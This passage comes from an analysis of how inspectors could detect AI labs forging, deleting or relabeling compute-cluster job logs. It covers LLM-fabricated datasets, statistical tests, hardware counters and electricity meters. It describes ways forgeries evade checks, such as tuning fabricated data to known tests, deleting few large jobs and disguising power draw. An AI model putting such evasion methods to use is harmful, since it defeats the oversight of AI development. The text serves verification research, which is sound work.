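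Rare events are probably still a weakness of forged logs. *GenAI for Systems* (2026), a review, questions whether synthetic traces preserve extreme values and unusual failures. Both the forger's program and the inspector have few real examples of these to work from. But a hardware fault affects many records at once, so even one badly imitated fault could help expose a forgery.

Generated records can also break rules that real ones must obey. *Large Language Models as Realistic Microservice Trace Generators* (2025) covers records of how the parts of an online service call one another, in which each call must fit the calls above and below it. Its language model writes the record one layer at a time and performs arithmetic and logical checks between layers, which made valid results much more common for complex cases. *TraceSynth* (2026) uses a neural network to generate records of an operating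 system's activity, then repairs violations in the output. Impossible entries may therefore expose a careless forger, but some forgeries may contain none.

One way to measure the quality of an imitation is to train a classifier to separate synthetic from real data. On an even mixture of the two, the accuracy of the best possible classifier is

½ + TV/2

If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time on new examples, the total variation distance between real and forged logs must be at least about 0.8. A classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't prove that the distance is small, because it may have missed the difference. For example, another classifier may still detect output that the one inside a GAN cannot.

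These studies are indirect evidence about forgery. Their programs did not have to produce job records, chip readings and storage logs that agreed with one another. On the other hand, none of the researchers was trying to deceive an inspector, and a lab trying to do so could spend much more.

### Datasets invented by language models

Tests of invented medical data come closer to a contest between forger and examiner. In 2023, Pesquisa FAPESP reported that a team led by the Italian eye surgeon Giuseppe Giannaccare had used GPT-4 to fabricate a clinical trial that wrongly showed one kind of corneal transplant to be better than another. The work took minutes, but specialists examined the file and found many flaws. A news story republished by AI Scholar describes names that did not match the patients' sex, missing correlations between related measurements and suspicious clusters of ages. Matthias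 Wjst's *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* also reports operations on weekends and too few distinct values.

Wjst then joined members of the original team in a second experiment to measure what happens when the forger knows the tests. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets and ran 304 checks on them. They then gave a customized version of the model detailed instructions based on the results, had it invent 12 more datasets and repeated the checks.

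| | Before the instructions | After the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of fabrication in 304 checks | 103 (34%) | 14 (5%) |
| Datasets that passed as authentic | Not reported | 4 of 12 |

The first 12 datasets all had visits on weekends and names that did not match the patients' gender. Seven had repetitive patterns in their last digits. After the instructions, so few signs of fabrication remained that they might not distinguish the datasets from genuine ones. If each check wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine results, 304 checks of genuine data would flag about 15.

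This is the most direct evidence that knowing the tests helps a forger, and the improvement is large. But Taloni and colleagues used the same checks to write the instructions and to judge the results, so the experiment does not show how the improved datasets would have fared against an examiner with different checks. Even under the known checks, eight of the 12 improved datasets still had suspicious distributions or other problems.

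Instrument readings resemble utilization traces more than patient records do. Frolov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, asked ChatGPT to produce fake measurements from quantum electronic devices. It wrote programs based on textbook equations, then added noise and sudden jumps. They also gave it recordings of the background noise from a common laboratory instrument, and it generated artificial noise with an identical frequency spectrum. An inspector should therefore not rely on the noise spectrum of a power trace to catch a forger who has a genuine recording.

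ChatGPT did worse on long series of measurements from one device. It lost track of earlier changes, could not reliably return to a previous version, and could not hold the gigabytes of files that a real experiment produces. Frolov and Kravchenko conclude that researchers should publish far more of their original data, because thousands of consistent files are harder to invent than a few plausible graphs. But they did not run a blind test, and these limits may not last. They note that the models improved considerably between 2023 and 2026, and a lab could use purpose-built software instead of a chatbot.

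People are bad at spotting fabricated results when they can't see the underlying records. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones and were right 40 to 51 percent of the time. Detectors designed for prose don't help much with numbers either. When Huang and colleagues applied two of them to tables of results, one scored 0.68 and the other 0.40, where guessing scores 0.5.

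*Scientific slop*, a commentary on AI and genomics, argues that fraud investigators are in an arms race they are "structurally positioned to lose", because inventing data is easy and checking it is slow. This seems right for investigators who have only the finished paper. An inspector is in a stronger position if an agreement gives access to the original files, the machines and the people who used them.

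### Why omission and relabeling are harder to detect

If a lab deletes records instead of inventing a whole log with false values in every line, the inspector sees only true values. If it deleted jobs at random, the remaining jobs would have the same distribution as before, and no test of their values could reveal the deletion, however long the log. But a lab with something to hide would delete particular jobs, which may slightly change the proportions among the rest.

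If b is the normal share of durations that begin with 1, and δ is the change in that share, the number of records needed for an expected z-score of 3 is

n = 9 × b(1 − b) ÷ δ²

| Change from 30.1% | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 760 |
| 1 point | 19,000 |
| 0.1 point | 1.9 million |
| 0.01 point | 190 million |

These figures assume independent records and a known reference distribution, so a real log would need more.

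Meta's two research clusters ran about 4 million jobs in 11 months, enough to detect a change of 0.07 percentage points in the share of durations beginning with 1, under those assumptions. A forger would have to delete about 3,900 jobs, all with durations beginning with 1, to cause that change. A longer log would let the forger delete more jobs before reaching the same z-score, because the number of deletions needed grows with the square root of the log's length. A log 100 times as long could lose ten times as many jobs.

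A lab might need to delete only one record to hide a large training run, because the whole run can be logged as a single job. A few such jobs use most of a cluster's GPU time, so tests that count records are weakest at detecting the deletions that matter most.

Counting chip-hours gives large jobs more weight, but a job's share of the total also depends on the period measured. The 64-chip job from March 11 used 769 chip-hours. On a cluster of 1,000 chips, that is less than 0.02 percent of the capacity available in six months, too little for any realistic electricity meter to detect. But the job occupied 6.4 percent of the chips while it was running. An inspector should therefore compare the log with meter readings hour by hour as well as in total.

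Relabeling a job doesn't change its duration, chip count or timestamps, so tests of those numbers give the same result. Changing one label among a million also barely affects how often each label occurs, so the inspector has to examine the job itself.

Small changes to genuine traces pose a similar problem. Frolov and Kravchenko had ChatGPT alter real measurements so that an ordinary result looked like evidence of a major discovery. One of the two alterations affected only a strip a few pixels wide, and they warn that software may struggle to detect such edits. Averaging makes detection even harder. Huang and colleagues score a paper by the median of its tables, which they acknowledge can hide one suspicious table among several normal ones. A monthly score for a cluster log could hide one false job in the same way.

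### What a forger cannot prepare for

Forgers can check their logs only against the tests they know about. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), which discusses scientific data generated by language models, points out that a vast number of possible datasets share any given set of statistics, but a real physical process could have produced only a tiny fraction of them. A log revised to pass ten published tests may therefore fail another test that the forger didn't know about.

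Suppose that a forgery would fail one in twenty of all the checks inspectors might use, and that inspectors choose among them at random. If the results are independent, the forgery has a 36 percent chance of passing 20 checks and about a 5 percent chance of passing 60. Honest logs would fail some checks too, so inspectors would need to know how often. They could seal any copy of their planned tests left with a third party, to keep the list from the lab.

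Keeping the tests secret has limits, though. Inspectors may have to reveal a test when they use it as evidence, and the next forger can then prepare for it. A lab may also reasonably object to an accusation based on a method it cannot examine. A secret test also has no more power than a public one against a forgery that matches the distribution of genuine logs in every respect.

The many connections between fields are a more lasting advantage. The nine fields in job 481207's record form 36 pairs, and the job is also connected to its traces, the jobs before and after it, and everything else on the same machines. Deleting the job could leave other users waiting for chips that the log shows as idle. Detailed records have helped expose false data in medicine. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined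 individual patients' data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44 percent. Those trials mostly predate today's language models, and the figure reflects the editors' judgment, not confirmed fraud.

A determined lab could write software that keeps all its own records consistent. The lab would have more trouble with records that it cannot see or change, such as an inspector's copy of earlier logs or readings from equipment that someone else controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses building some of this equipment into AI chips, including secure meters and monotonic counters, which can only count upward. If such a counter numbered every job, a deleted record would leave a gap that the lab could not close by renumbering the rest. But the hardware would have to resist tampering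 by skilled attackers, possibly including governments, and the paper describes that as an unsolved problem.

An electricity meter outside the lab's control is simpler. Kimpson and colleagues tested one in simulation against an operator who knew the detection method, its settings and its threshold, but could not tamper with the meter. The most effective of the eight kinds of disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale training experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent.

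These detection rates might not hold at a data center with large batteries, which the simulation did not include, because batteries could smooth out the power draw. But the operator in this test knew everything about the method and was still usually caught, because evading the meter required changing how the chips ran as well as the log entries.
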